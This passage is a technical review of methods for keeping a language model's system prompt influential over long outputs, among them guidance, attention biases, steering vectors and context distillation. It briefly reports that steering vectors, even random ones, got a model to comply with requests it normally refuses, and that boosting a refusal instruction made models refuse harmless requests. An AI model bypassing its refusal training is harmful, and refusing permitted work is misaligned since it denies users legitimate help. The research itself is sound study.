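Sanchez and colleagues tested guidance on a chatbot, GPT4All-J, with 25 system prompts, such as a request for a sad response. They used the chatbot's default system prompt for the second prediction, so guidance amplified only what the new instruction added. In a blind comparison with 611 votes, people judged that the guided answer followed the system prompt better 75% of the time at γ = 3. Guided answers stayed as relevant to the user's question as unguided ones until γ reached 4.

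Guidance helped less with programming. The smallest model tested solved 11.0% of problems in one attempt without guidance, 11.8% at γ = 1.1 and 8.6% at γ = 2. With 100 attempts per problem, even γ = 1.1 lowered the share solved from 22.0% to 20.1%, because guidance makes the attempts more alike.

Making two predictions roughly doubles the computation, so Sanchez and colleagues also compared guided models with unguided ones twice the size. They found no significant difference on five of nine benchmarks, and the guided and larger models each did better on two of the other four. Most of these benchmarks require answers of only a word or two, so they can't show whether guidance counters the prompt's fading influence.

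### Split-softmax and logit biases

Li and colleagues proposed changing the attention weights instead. Their method, split-softmax, raises the prompt's share of a head's attention from π to π^k, where k is between 0 and 1. A smaller k gives a stronger effect. The method multiplies the weight of every prompt token by π^k/π and the weight of every other token by (1 − π^k)/(1 − π). For example, with π = 0.04 and k = 0.5, the prompt's share rises to 0.2. Each prompt token's weight is multiplied by 5, and every other token's weight falls to 83% of what it was.

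A logit bias makes the adjustment before the softmax. Adding B to the score of every prompt token changes the prompt's share to

π′ = π e^B / (π e^B + 1 − π).

A bias of ln 6, or about 1.8, also raises a share of 4% to 20%. The methods differ in how the correction changes as the text grows. With a constant bias, the prompt's share still eventually falls in proportion to 1/t. Xiang multiplies the growing bias from the test of dilution by a strength s, giving s·ln(n/P), where n is the number of visible tokens and P is the number of prompt tokens. A strength below 1 slows the decline in the prompt's share without stopping it. Split-softmax behaves much like a growing bias with s = 1 − k, because increasing a small share from π to π^k takes a bias of roughly (1 − k)·ln(1/π).

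For a 200-token prompt in a head that would otherwise spread its attention evenly, the prompt's share is:

| Generated tokens | No change | Split-softmax, k = 0.5 | Constant bias, ln 6 | Growing bias, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 71% | 86% | 59% |
| 2,000 | 9.1% | 30% | 38% | 25% |
| 8,000 | 2.4% | 16% | 13% | 14% |
| 100,000 | 0.2% | 4.5% | 1.2% | 4.3% |

The constant bias adds the most weight early, when the prompt needs it least. The other two overtake it by token 8,000.

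An attention sink can absorb much of the extra weight. In the earlier example, the first token holds 9% of the attention at token 8,000 and the prompt's other 199 tokens hold 2.2%. Split-softmax with k = 0.5 raises the total from about 11% to 33%, but 27 of those points go to the sink and the instruction gets less than 7%.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) notes that a token's contribution also depends on the vector that an attention head reads from it. Extra attention to an instruction can't help much if the head extracts little useful information from it.

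### A comparison over eight rounds

Li and colleagues compared guidance and split-softmax with repeating the system prompt before user messages, using LLaMA2-chat-70B in eight-round conversations. Because the three methods have different strength settings, the researchers compared them by how much they reduced accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with the questions asked partway through a conversation. All three methods lowered MMLU accuracy as they made the chatbot follow its system prompt more closely.

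When the methods were set to have about the same MMLU loss, guidance worked very well in the first round but much less well later. Split-softmax did better than repetition early in the conversation but worse late. Averaged over the conversation, split-softmax matched or beat the other two methods at a given MMLU loss, and unlike repetition it used no extra context.

The decline of guidance is expected if the system prompt's direct influence shrinks. By the later rounds, the chatbot's own replies show what the prompt asked for, so the predictions with and without it may differ little. Repetition has the opposite pattern, probably because copies accumulate and the latest one is always close to the next reply. Li and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

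The comparison is also small. To save computation, the researchers used five system prompts, one from each benchmark category, in 20 ordered pairs. They measured MMLU accuracy at only one point in the conversation, so the methods may not have reduced it equally in later rounds.

### Keeping a story in French

Xiang tested the growing bias on internal traces and behaviour. In trained Pythia-160m, a half-strength bias (s = 0.5) lowered the fading exponent α in the last measured layer from 0.65 to 0.48. At that rate, 33% of the offset at token 100 remains at token 1,000, compared with 22% without the bias. The bias also raised perplexity by 2.6%. An equally strong bias on the start of the continuation raised perplexity by 1.3% and barely changed α in that layer.

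Strengthening the prompt seems to raise perplexity less when the prompt is relevant to what follows. These continuations were unrelated to the prompts, so extra attention to the prompt was mostly a distraction. In a preliminary run on text the model had written from the prompt, half strength raised perplexity by only 1.3%.

In the 2,048-token French test, half strength raised the share of outputs entirely in French from 31% to 94% for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the share rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, depending on the bias.

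The bias also made the larger model write about its instruction more often. The share of outputs that did so in their second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Much of this was filler caused by the forced length. A language detector would still count a French paragraph about the need to write in French as a success.

A constant bias with the same average strength as the growing one kept the larger model in French just as well and caused less of this echoing. If the instruction failed mainly because its influence faded, the growing bias should have worked better, since it adds more weight late in the text.

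Xiang found no clear advantage in the eight-turn conversations either:

| Bias on the system prompt | French share, last three turns | Conversations entirely in French |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78% |
| Growing, s = 0.1 | 0.90 | 84% |
| Constant, same average | 0.94 | 84% |
| Growing, s = 0.25 | 0.96 | 91% |
| Constant, same average | 0.94 | 88% |

Each row covers only 32 conversations. The largest difference in the last column is 25 versus 29 conversations, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time. Echoing was less of a problem here. It appeared mainly in the first reply and returned to its usual level in later turns. The replies also became about 10% shorter.

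### Attention steering in other models

Two groups have tested similar methods on a wider range of instructions. In *Spotlight Your Instructions*, Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025) set a target ψ for the instruction's share of attention. Their method, SpotLight, adds ln(ψ/π) to the instruction's attention scores only when a head gives the instruction a smaller share, π. This bias grows as the text lengthens and the instruction's share shrinks. With a target of 10%, the 200-token prompt in the table above would have a share of 9.3% after 8,000 tokens and 9.1% after 100,000.

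On IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters followed every instruction in an average of 43% of prompts without SpotLight and 51% with it. The paper's text reports an average relative gain of 26%, but in its table only the smallest model improves that much. In five-turn conversations, accuracy fell by 18.2% between the first and last turns without SpotLight and by 9.3% with it. Repeating the instructions at every turn limited the fall to about 5%, but accuracy was higher with SpotLight. Combining the two improved the results further. With Llama 3.1 8B, SpotLight increased the time per IFEval answer from 3.7 to 4.9 seconds.

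Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, use a constant bias in every head and layer. They describe instruction-following as a competition between rules, in which m rules from the instruction and k rules from the rest of the context apply to the next step. In their model, the bias multiplies the force needed to override the instruction by

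(m e^B + k) / (m + k).

With one instruction rule and e^B = 10, this factor is 1.9 with nine competing rules and 1.09 with 99. If the number of competing rules grows as the text gets longer, a constant bias protects the instruction less and less.

The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 15 tasks. The bias raised success at adopting a persona from 86% to 93% and at expressing an emotion from 69% to 88%. It made no difference to question answering.

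Too much attention to an instruction can make a model neglect the rest of the request. With SpotLight's attention target set at 40%, a model told to sound sad was asked how it defined art, and it wrote about its sadness without answering. An older method, PASTA, selects certain attention heads and reduces their attention to everything except the instruction. When Venkateswaran and Contractor used it to strengthen an instruction to refuse harmful requests, two models refused every harmless request as well.

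### Why better adherence doesn't prove fading

Extra weight on a prompt can improve adherence even if the prompt's influence never faded. If the risk of switching out of French is the same at every token, the 31% success rate of Xiang's smaller model corresponds to a risk of one in 1,750 per token, as calculated earlier, and the 94% rate corresponds to one in 33,000. A bias that cut a constant risk by a factor of 19 would produce the whole improvement.

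SpotLight's gains on IFEval support the same caution. The answers there are fairly short and come right after the instructions, so the instructions' influence has little distance over which to fade. The models still improved, which suggests that they gave the instructions too little weight from the start.

The five-turn conversations are better evidence that steering counters a decline, because SpotLight's advantage grew with each turn on average. But the advantage could also have grown because SpotLight prevented early violations that later replies would otherwise have imitated. Venkateswaran and Contractor acknowledge that none of their tests required particularly long responses.

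Xiang's causal test of dilution shows that extra attention can preserve the prompt's internal trace, and the French test shows that extra attention can keep a model in French. Neither shows that the model switched to English because it lost the trace. A stronger test would start with text that has followed the instruction so far, switch on the bias at token 100 or token 4,000, and compare the gains. If the prompt's influence fades, the gain should be larger at token 4,000.

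### Steering vectors

A steering vector changes the residual stream without using the prompt. In the simplest version, the software adds the same vector v to the internal state h at one layer for every token:

h′ = h + αv,

where α is the strength. Researchers often compute v as the average difference between internal states when a model shows a behaviour and when it doesn't. The push is as strong at token 10,000 as at token 10, so dilution can't weaken it.

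Steering can damage the text, however. In *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), steering Llama 3.1 8B away from toxic language at every token raised perplexity from 23 to 49 and a measure of repeated three-token phrases from 0.01 to 0.12. Steering only a fifth of the tokens kept perplexity at 27 and the repetition measure at 0.03. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports that the effect on behaviour levels off as steering gets stronger, while perplexity and repetition rise sharply.

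Some methods therefore vary the strength of the push. One approach in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) leaves a token alone if its state already points far enough in the desired direction, and otherwise scales the correction to the shortfall. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) proposes a push that starts strong and weakens over time. This is the opposite of compensating for a prompt's fading influence, but it makes sense if the early text can sustain the behaviour.

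Steering may also change a model's behaviour simply by disturbing the model. When Guardieiro and colleagues tested whether steering could make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse, a random vector succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 66% for the best purpose-built vector and 59% for their attention bias. Tests of steering vectors therefore need random vectors of the same size as a control, just as tests of re-injection need neutral text.

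*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested ways of steering Qwen3-8B towards five concepts over 20 turns of conversation. With a system prompt, the share of replies that were both fluent and about the concept fell from 91% to 71%, because the replies drifted away from the concept while staying fluent. With a standard steering vector, it fell from 36% to 10% as the model got stuck in repetition. With the paper's own steering method, it fell from 93% to 80%, although the share of replies about the concept rose from 95% to 98%. So constant steering can prevent drift away from a concept while the text still becomes less fluent.

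The damage may build up because the model stores altered states in its key–value cache and reads them again at later tokens. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, cite a study by Kang and colleagues that identifies this "contamination" as a cause of failure in steered conversations. But the paper's own measurements seem to be evidence against this explanation. When Sun, Lu and colleagues pushed the state at a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B, it had moved back by almost the same amount by the next token.

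A push at one layer changes only that layer's output and the layers above it. The next token's state at the same layer depends on the layers below, which the push didn't reach, so the push can affect that state only through the choice of token. This is why the push has to be repeated at every token. Its side effects can still accumulate because the layers above can attend to the altered states. The measurements cover only 50-token outputs and two late layers, so they can't show how much accumulates in a long text.

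Software can also write guidance directly into the cache. *Memory Inception* (2026) tested this in dialogues where the desired behaviour changed partway through. With cache entries, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 0.65 for following the new guidance after 24 turns, compared with 0.50 with a steering vector and 0.34 with a prompt. Its reasoning score was lower with cache entries (7.8) than with the prompt (8.5). With Llama 3.1 8B, the steering vector did slightly better than the cache entries.

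Another option is to steer only at natural breaks. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) added a vector at paragraph breaks in Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning to discourage it from rechecking its work. On school mathematics problems, this cut the number of tokens by 46% and accuracy by 0.8 points. On competition problems, models of every size tested lost 3 to 7 points, because the vector suppressed useful checks along with useless ones. With the vector at full strength, the smallest model also switched into Chinese in 37% of its outputs on these problems.

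Unlike a prompt, a fixed vector can't express a condition such as "check only when something looks wrong". The same is true of "Close with the word *fin*", because a constant push towards that word would make it more likely throughout the story, not just at the end.

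## Where the training signal lies in text scored under a prompt

Developers can train a prompt's effect into a model's weights instead of strengthening the prompt at every token. The model then behaves as if it had the prompt even when it doesn't. This is called context distillation. One way is to run the model on the same text with and without the prompt, then train it to give the same next-token probabilities without the prompt as it gave with it. How much training signal a long text provides depends on how much the prompt still changes the predictions late in the text.

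### A loss made of direct influence

On-policy self-distillation, which Zhao, Xie and colleagues introduced in 2026, applies this idea to reasoning. A model called the student reads a problem x and writes an answer. A frozen copy of the original model, the self-teacher, reads the same problem, the student's answer and some extra context C, usually a worked solution. "On-policy" means that the student learns from text it wrote itself. With p₀ for the frozen model, p_θ for the student and h for the answer up to token t, the loss for an answer of N tokens is

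L = (1/N) Σₜ D( p₀(· | x, C, h) ‖ p_θ(· | x, h) ),

which training averages over many problems and answers.

Before the first update, the student and the teacher have the same weights and read the same text h. Only C can make their predictions differ, so each term of the sum is exactly the direct influence of C on that token. Where C doesn't change the prediction, the term and its gradient are both zero. The gradient with respect to the student's score for a vocabulary entry w is p_θ(w | x, h) − p₀(w | x, C, h).

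Later in training, a term can be positive even where C has no effect, because the student has moved away from the original model. The teacher's prediction there is the same as the original model's without C, so the term can pull the student back towards that model but provides no training signal about C.

In Marklová and colleagues' poem experiment, a prompt's direct influence shrank within 100 tokens. If the same happens in a worked solution, the later tokens of a long answer should carry less training signal than the early ones.

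### The signal at each position

Later tokens carry less signal. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (September 2026), Li, Xue and colleagues measured the divergence in five models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters before any training. Each model wrote two answers of up to 6,144 tokens to each of 2,048 mathematics problems, and its self-teacher then scored them. The last column below is each average multiplied by the number of tokens in the window, which estimates how the total is spread over a full-length answer.

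| Tokens of the answer | Average divergence per token | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1–128 | 0.287 | 9% |
| 129–256 | 0.190 | 6% |
| 257–512 | 0.126 | 8% |
| 513–1,024 | 0.087 | 11% |
| 1,025–2,048 | 0.067 | 16% |
| 2,049–4,096 | 0.056 | 27% |
| 4,097–6,144 | 0.048 | 23% |

The training signal per token falls to a sixth of its early value. But there are many more late tokens, so about two-thirds of the total signal still comes after token 1,024.

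Only long answers reach the last windows, and long answers may differ from short ones. Li and colleagues therefore also compared early and late tokens within the same long answers, and still found a decline. For Qwen3-1.7B, the divergence fell from 0.299 in the first 128 tokens to 0.041 after token 4,096. The share of positions where the student and teacher differed on the most likely token fell from 9.7% to 3.7%.

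The late signal is also less even. In Qwen3-1.7B, the standard deviation of the divergence was about four times its mean in the first window and eleven times its mean in the last. Li and colleagues treat this as a lower signal-to-noise ratio. It could also mean that a few late tokens still depend strongly on the solution while the rest hardly depend on it, which would resemble the isolated peaks that appeared in reasoning traces when only the opening word changed.

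### Training on early or late tokens

To see which positions are useful, Li and colleagues trained two reasoning models on only 256 tokens per answer. They used either the first 256, a random 256 of the first 1,024, or the last 256 of the first 1,024. After 100 training steps, each model answered 120 competition problems eight times. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Tokens used for training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo-3-7B-Think | Average |
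|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 34.0 | 63.5 | 48.8 |
| First 256 | 38.1 | 60.8 | 49.5 |
| Random 256 | 35.2 | 59.1 | 47.1 |
| Last 256 | 34.3 | 61.3 | 47.8 |

The first 256 tokens gave the best average accuracy and the random tokens the worst. The paper describes the last 256 as the worst choice because they gave the longest outputs and the fewest problems solved at least once in eight attempts. The advantage of early tokens comes entirely from Qwen3-1.7B, where it held up on average over three training runs. All three choices made OLMo less accurate, and the last 256 tokens harmed it slightly less than the first. Differences of a point mean little here, since the untrained Qwen model's score varied between 34.0 and 35.3 depending on the random seed.

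The "last" tokens, 769 to 1,024, also come early in a typical answer. These models write more than 18,000 tokens per answer on average in the test, so the experiment compares the very beginning of an answer with a slightly later part of its first tenth.

Another experiment varied the length of the training answers and used every token in them. Qwen3-1.7B scored 38.1% after training on 256-token answers, 35.3% with 1,024 tokens and 30.8% with 6,144. Qwen3-4B scored 62.3% before training, and 60.9%, 57.9% and 51.6% after training on the same three lengths. Both models ended up clearly worse than before training. Late tokens with no signal would only have weakened the effect of the early ones, leaving the models close to where they started, so the longer text contained a harmful training signal.

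Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More*, found a similar advantage for short answers when the teacher was instead a separate, usually stronger model that sees the same prompt as the student and no extra context. Their method, Early Stopping Rollout, ends each training answer after 100 tokens.

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 51.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark before training. With Qwen3-1.7B as its teacher, it reached 65.9% when its training answers were stopped early and 62.4% when they ran to full length. Stopping anywhere between 50 and 200 tokens worked about equally well. Stopping early also cut the time for a training step from 194 seconds to 8, mostly because the student generated far less text.

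The advantage reversed when Zhou and colleagues updated all the weights of the same student instead of training a small set of added ones, with full answers reaching 58.2% and early stopping 56.2%. When Qwen3-1.7B learned from Qwen3-4B, full answers lowered its test accuracy from 69.2% to 65.9%, while early stopping left it unchanged.

Early stopping would also fail for some prompts. With "Close with the word *fin*", nearly all of the signal comes at the end of the story, so training on only the first 100 tokens would miss it. Zhou and colleagues tested mathematics, programming and function calls, and Li and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, so neither study covers an instruction that takes effect late.

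### Why late tokens might teach less

A developer might want to train a model to answer only in French without being told to. The student doesn't see the instruction, so it writes a story in English. A teacher that does see the instruction then scores the story. At the first token, the teacher gives French a much higher probability than English. By token 500, its context includes several paragraphs of English, so it may well predict more English, which would leave the student little to learn from that part of the story.

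One possible reason is that the instruction's effect has faded inside the teacher. Another is that the teacher still has full access to the instruction but is scoring a story it would not have written, and the English text outweighs the instruction. The language may also be settled at the start. A student that learns to open in French will probably continue in French, so it needs little training on the later text.

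Fading of the context cannot be the only cause of a strong early signal. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the teacher had no extra context that could fade, yet its predictions still differed most from the student's near the beginning. A direct test for fading in a self-teacher is to move C next to a late token and score the same text again. If the divergence rises, the teacher had lost some of its access to C, as midway reminders assume. If it stays low, C may have become redundant, for example because the student has already worked out the same solution.

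Zhou and colleagues tested how well a teacher model finishes answers that a student model began. Starting from the problem alone, the teacher solved 65.3% of MATH-500. It solved 62.7% when continuing after 100 student tokens, and only 51.8% after 300. The student solves 51.0% by itself, so the teacher's advantage shrank from 14 points to less than one.

They conclude that the teacher gradually stops correcting the student and merely continues its text. But the student may also have chosen a bad approach in those 300 tokens, and then even a teacher that judged every later token well might fail. Repeating the test only with beginnings from which the student reached the right answer would help separate the two explanations.

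Some further evidence supports the unfamiliar path explanation. When Gemma-2-2B learned from Qwen3-4B, a model from another family, training was stable with 50-token answers but not with 100-token answers. If only the student's choice of approach mattered, the usable length shouldn't depend so much on how different the two models are.

Early tokens can settle how a model approaches a problem. Zhou and colleagues give the example of finding the area of a right triangle with two equal sides from its height. In the first 100 tokens, the model names the unknown side and relates it to the height. The last 100 tokens are algebra that almost any model could finish. In their main experiment, training on the first 100 tokens also reduced the divergence at later, untrained positions by 30 to 40%.

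One would expect this if the later text follows from the early choices. However, every update changes weights that the model uses at all positions, so the student might also have learned the teacher's general style. One test would be to have the untrained student finish answers that the trained student had begun. If it did nearly as well as the trained student, the benefit would have to come from those first tokens. This is plausible because changing an opening word had a large effect on reasoning traces.

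Fading and an early choice of approach would both mean that late tokens teach little, but neither explains why longer training answers pushed accuracy below its starting level. The drop could come from a teacher that predicts poorly on unfamiliar text, or from a small, constant difference in style between the two prompts, if the student absorbs it over thousands of tokens.

### The case for trusting late tokens more

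Liu, Wang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?* (May 2026). They tested whether a student can act on the teacher's suggestions. Qwen3-4B first solved a problem without help. The same model, with the correct answer in its prompt, then reviewed the solution and proposed alternatives at points where it was uncertain. The researchers inserted each alternative, removed the answer from the prompt and let the model continue from there.

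They kept only solutions that were originally correct, which gave 279 uncertain points from 61 problems. At 271 of them, the alternatives usually still led to the right answer. The other 8 points were mostly early in the solution. Position separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.83, although the confidence interval runs from 0.66 to 0.95. The teacher's uncertainty at a point barely separated them, with an AUROC of at most 0.57.

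Liu and colleagues therefore gave later tokens more weight in the loss. With r for a token's relative position in the answer, from 0 to 1, the weight is

w = 0.25 + 0.75 · σ((r − 0.30) / 0.10),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The weight is 0.29 at the start of the answer, 0.63 at 30% of its length and 0.96 at 60%.

The gains over equal weights were small. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 76.2% on one set of competition problems and from 66.7% to 67.8% on another, but fell from 43.9% to 43.3% on a third. The average over four benchmarks rose by 0.4 points, and two other models gained 0.4 and 0.5. Scores from repeated tests of the same model on the competition problems typically varied by about a point.

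These results don't really contradict those of Zhou and colleagues. Liu and colleagues looked only at correct solutions, where the late text is by definition on a path to the answer. Zhou and colleagues included failed solutions, where the teacher works from text that already contains the student's mistakes. Near the end of a correct solution, an alternative can also be safe because the teacher may only be choosing between two phrasings of the same step, and the student learns little from that choice. After an early alternative, the student also has more left to write, and so more chances to go wrong for unrelated reasons. A fair comparison would continue from the student's own token at the same points and count how often that fails.

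### A large divergence can come from the wrong source

Choosing training tokens by how much the student and teacher disagree, instead of by position, worked poorly when Zhou and colleagues tried it. They trained the student on the 100 tokens of highest divergence in each answer, which accounted for about 93% of the total loss. The student reached 53.4%, compared with 62.4% when it trained on every token and 65.9% when it trained on the first 100. The tokens with the remaining 7% of the loss must therefore matter a great deal.

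Smoother selection can help a little. In *Learning What to Distill*, Liang, Zhang and Gao (2026) weight each token by both the divergence and the student's uncertainty, with a threshold that adapts during training. This beat equal weighting by 0.6 points on average for models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and by 0.2 points for one with 8 billion.

One reason for these modest results is that the divergence measures the effect of everything in the teacher's prompt, including its wording, length and format. To test how much of the divergence comes from the solution itself, Li and colleagues replaced the solution with a different problem and its solution. Averaged over ten models, the divergence was 0.108 with the right solution and 0.054 with the unrelated one, so half of the apparent signal can arise without any information about the problem at hand.

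The same substitution had a surprisingly small effect on training. These are averages over five models, in percent, with the change from the original models in brackets:

| What the teacher sees | 256-token answers | 1,024-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 50.5 (+0.9) | 48.6 (−1.0) |
| Unrelated problem and solution | 48.9 (−0.7) | 48.5 (−1.0) |
| Final answer only | 45.9 (−3.7) | 44.6 (−5.0) |

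With short training answers, the right solution gave results 1.6 points better than an unrelated one. With longer answers, the advantage nearly vanished, as one would expect if the solution's content mattered mainly near the beginning. The final answer alone produced the smallest divergence, 0.016, but hurt performance the most.

Even the correctness of that final answer seemed to matter little. In a separate test with Qwen3-1.7B, a teacher with correct answers raised accuracy from 34.0% to 39.9%, while a teacher with wrong answers, made by changing each number n to 10n + 1, raised it to 42.2%. Li and colleagues point out that these wrong answers still contain the digits of the right ones, but answers altered by randomly chosen rules gave 40.8%. Each result comes from a single training run.

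In another control, the teacher had no privileged information. Qwen3 models can write a long chain of thought before answering or skip it. Li and colleagues had three of these models write training answers without the long reasoning, and the teacher scored those answers in reasoning mode. Tested in reasoning mode, the students improved from 53.5% to 56.2% when the teacher had the solution and to 55.4% when it didn't. About 70% of the gain therefore came from the difference in mode.

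A large divergence can be misleading, as the reverse combination shows. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote in reasoning mode and its teacher scored the text in non-reasoning mode, the divergence was 0.468, more than three times its value with matching modes, but training on it cut accuracy from 34.0% to 19.2%.

Differences in instructions can also have strong, sometimes unintended effects. In one run, the only difference between the prompts was that the student was told to give a concise solution and the teacher a detailed one. Context distillation should have made the student more detailed, but on a test with neither instruction, its answers shrank from 18,600 tokens to 12,600 and its accuracy fell to 23.1%. Swapping the instructions lengthened the answers to 25,000 tokens and raised accuracy to 36.3%, slightly higher than after training with the full solution.

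### What the teacher should see

These controls suggest choosing a context for what the student learns from it, not for how strongly it changes the teacher's predictions. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, compared full solutions, which averaged 657 tokens, with much shorter hints. One kind of hint named a strategy, another described how to frame the problem, and a third gave only its category, in about 18 tokens. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of competition problems, in percent:

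| Teacher's context | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 35.9 | 60.3 | 62.1 |
| Full solution | 43.9 | 63.4 | 66.7 |
| Named strategy | 40.8 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| Framing of the problem | 42.8 | 64.8 | 66.9 |
| Problem category | 43.6 | 64.6 | 67.2 |
| Final answer only | 42.1 | 63.6 | 66.8 |

The full solution caused the largest divergence at every model size, but it was the best context only for the smallest model. The differences in score are small, and each score is the best of eight checkpoints, chosen separately for each problem set. Still, the framing and category hints also beat the full solution on average over three training runs with each of the two larger models.

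All three models improved with every context, even the final answer alone, which had lowered accuracy in the experiments of Li and colleagues. The set-up may explain the difference, because Tian and colleagues had the student write without long reasoning while the teacher scored in reasoning mode. That combination produced most of its gain even without a solution. For the 4-billion-parameter model, every context added more than 3 points, but the best and worst differed by only 1.4, so much of the improvement may not depend on what the teacher saw.

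*Adaptive Teacher Exposure for Self-Distillation in LLM Reasoning* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) always gave the teacher the final answer but varied how much of the reasoning came with it. For Qwen3-1.7B, revealing the first half of the reasoning worked better than revealing all of it, even though the divergence grew as the teacher received more. Using a small controller to adjust the amount during training improved results by 1.0 to 2.3 points over always revealing the full solution, across three model sizes.

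The best amount also depended on the problem's difficulty, with the full reasoning working best for easy problems and the final answer alone for hard ones. Han and colleagues suggest that a teacher given the complete solution to a hard problem recommends steps too far beyond the student's current ability for the student to learn from.

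## What a model learns when context is re-supplied in its training text

The self-teachers in those experiments received different kinds of context, but always before the answer. A developer could also repeat the context at intervals within the answer, so that every late token has a copy nearby. Anyone who trains a model on that text has to decide what to do with the copies.

### Keep, mask or delete

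Suppose a model writes a 4,000-token story after the prompt "answer only in French", and software inserts a short reminder about every 500 tokens. With x for the prompt, s₁, s₂, … for the stretches of story and r for the reminder, the text is x, s₁, r, s₂, r, s₃ and so on. Ordinary training makes each token more probable given everything before it. Training on every token after the prompt therefore minimises

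−Σ log p(sᵢ | x, s₁, r, …, r) − Σ log p(r | x, s₁, r, …, sᵢ).

The first sum teaches the model to continue a story with a recent reminder in view, while the second teaches it to write reminders. The model can copy the wording of each reminder from the previous one, so it mainly has to learn when they come. If the software inserts them at random, the model learns to start one with a probability of about 1 in 500 at each token, and 98% of its 2,000-token outputs will contain at least one. This could be useful, because the model would repeat the instruction by itself and software could remove the reminders before anyone reads the text. But the model could also write reminders of instructions that nobody gave, much as the model in Ono Filho's notebooks invented test results.

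Masking keeps the reminders as input but drops the second sum. The late tokens depend on the nearest reminder as before, but the model isn't trained to write one, so in use software has to supply them. Otherwise, the model has to write thousands of tokens with only a distant prompt, which it never did in training. It may have learned to ignore the distant prompt, because a nearer copy always contained the same information. But repeating context in training doesn't always make a model depend on the repeats. When Sun and colleagues repeated an image in their training solutions, accuracy rose even if the model later saw the image only once.

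Deleting the reminders leaves

−Σ log p(sᵢ | x, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁).

After the developer deletes the reminders, the new model has to predict the late tokens from the original prompt and the story so far, although the model that wrote them had just read a reminder. The new model learns to write at token 3,000 as if someone had reminded it, without expecting a reminder in use. If the developer deletes x as well, this becomes a form of context distillation, and the model will tend to write in French for every user. Any reactions to the reminders also remain in the text. The model may learn to write a sentence such as "As requested, the story continues in French" when no reminder has appeared.

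Nobody seems to have trained a model on the same long texts in all three ways and compared the results. Researchers have directly compared keeping and masking, but for other kinds of inserted text. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes two models trained on a corpus containing an invented "quarantine" token. The models differed only in whether they were trained to predict that token. After further training on risky advice, the masked model was markedly safer under an ordinary assistant prompt and kept slightly more of its general ability. The researchers don't know why masking matters so much.

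The other comparisons come from models that learn to use a search engine, where software pastes search results into the middle of the model's reasoning. In *Search-R1* (2025), masking the results made training more stable and improved performance. In *ZeroSearch* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 36.1% on seven sets of questions with masking and 34.5% without it. Both methods use reinforcement learning, which without masking would reward or punish the model for text it didn't write. Masking might matter less for a fixed reminder, which soon becomes predictable, than for search results, which differ every time.

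### A late position in numbers

The following invented figures show how much a reminder could add to the training signal. At token 3,000, the next token either obeys the instruction or doesn't. The divergence is measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits) from the model's prediction without the instruction, as in self-distillation.

| What the model sees | Probability of the obedient token | KL divergence |
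|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.60 | 0 |
| Instruction at the start only | 0.62 | 0.0008 |
| Instruction at the start and a reminder just before the token | 0.95 | 0.33 |

The last value is 0.95 ln(0.95/0.60) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.40). It is about 400 times the value above it, but that ratio overstates how much more the model learns. The gradient on the obedient token's score is the gap between the two probabilities, which grows only about 18-fold, from 0.02 to 0.35.

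If the model trains on sampled text instead of probabilities, the gradient is the same on average but noisier. The text contains the obedient token at 62% or 95% of the relevant positions. For a gap of two standard errors, it takes about 2,400 of these positions to distinguish 62% from 60%, but only about eight to distinguish 95% from 60%.

The reminder adds much less where the preceding text already makes the instruction clear. After several pages of French, it might raise the probability of another French token only from 0.94 to 0.95, a divergence of 0.0009 nats.

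A larger signal can also come from the reminder's side effects. Suppose the model mentions the instruction 10% of the time after a reminder, but only 0.1% of the time at the same point without one. This difference alone produces a divergence of 0.37 nats, slightly more than the useful change in the table. A student trained to match these probabilities would learn to talk about its instructions as well as follow them. Tian and colleagues likewise found that the context with the largest divergence wasn't the best one for their two larger models.

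No published experiment seems to have measured how a self-teacher's predictions change when the context appears again midway through the student's answer. The real gain might be much smaller than in this example, especially when averaged over the hundreds of tokens between reminders.

### Tags on every sentence

Researchers have more experience with short labels inside training documents. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) put a "good" or "bad" tag before every sentence or line of computer code. An automatic scorer chose the tags, for example by estimating how toxic a sentence was. The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens to predict both the tags and the text. When asked for "good" text, the models produced text with an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary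 training.

Korbak and colleagues state that tagging each segment worked "substantially better" than tagging whole documents, but they give no figures. The advantage may also have little to do with distance from the tag. If an article contains one insult, a "bad" tag at the start also covers dozens of harmless sentences, while sentence tags show which one is the insult. Sentence tags therefore add information that a repeated prompt would not. Copying the document's tag in front of every sentence would test the effect of repetition alone.

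To generate ordinary prose, the researchers supplied one "good" tag at the start and blocked the model from writing more tags. The toxicity scores above come from this setting, so models trained with a tag on every sentence could work with a single one. However, the samples were at most 128 tokens long, too short to show how long the effect of one tag lasts. For Python code, the models could re-inject the tag themselves by writing a new "good" tag before each line, and software removed these tags afterwards.

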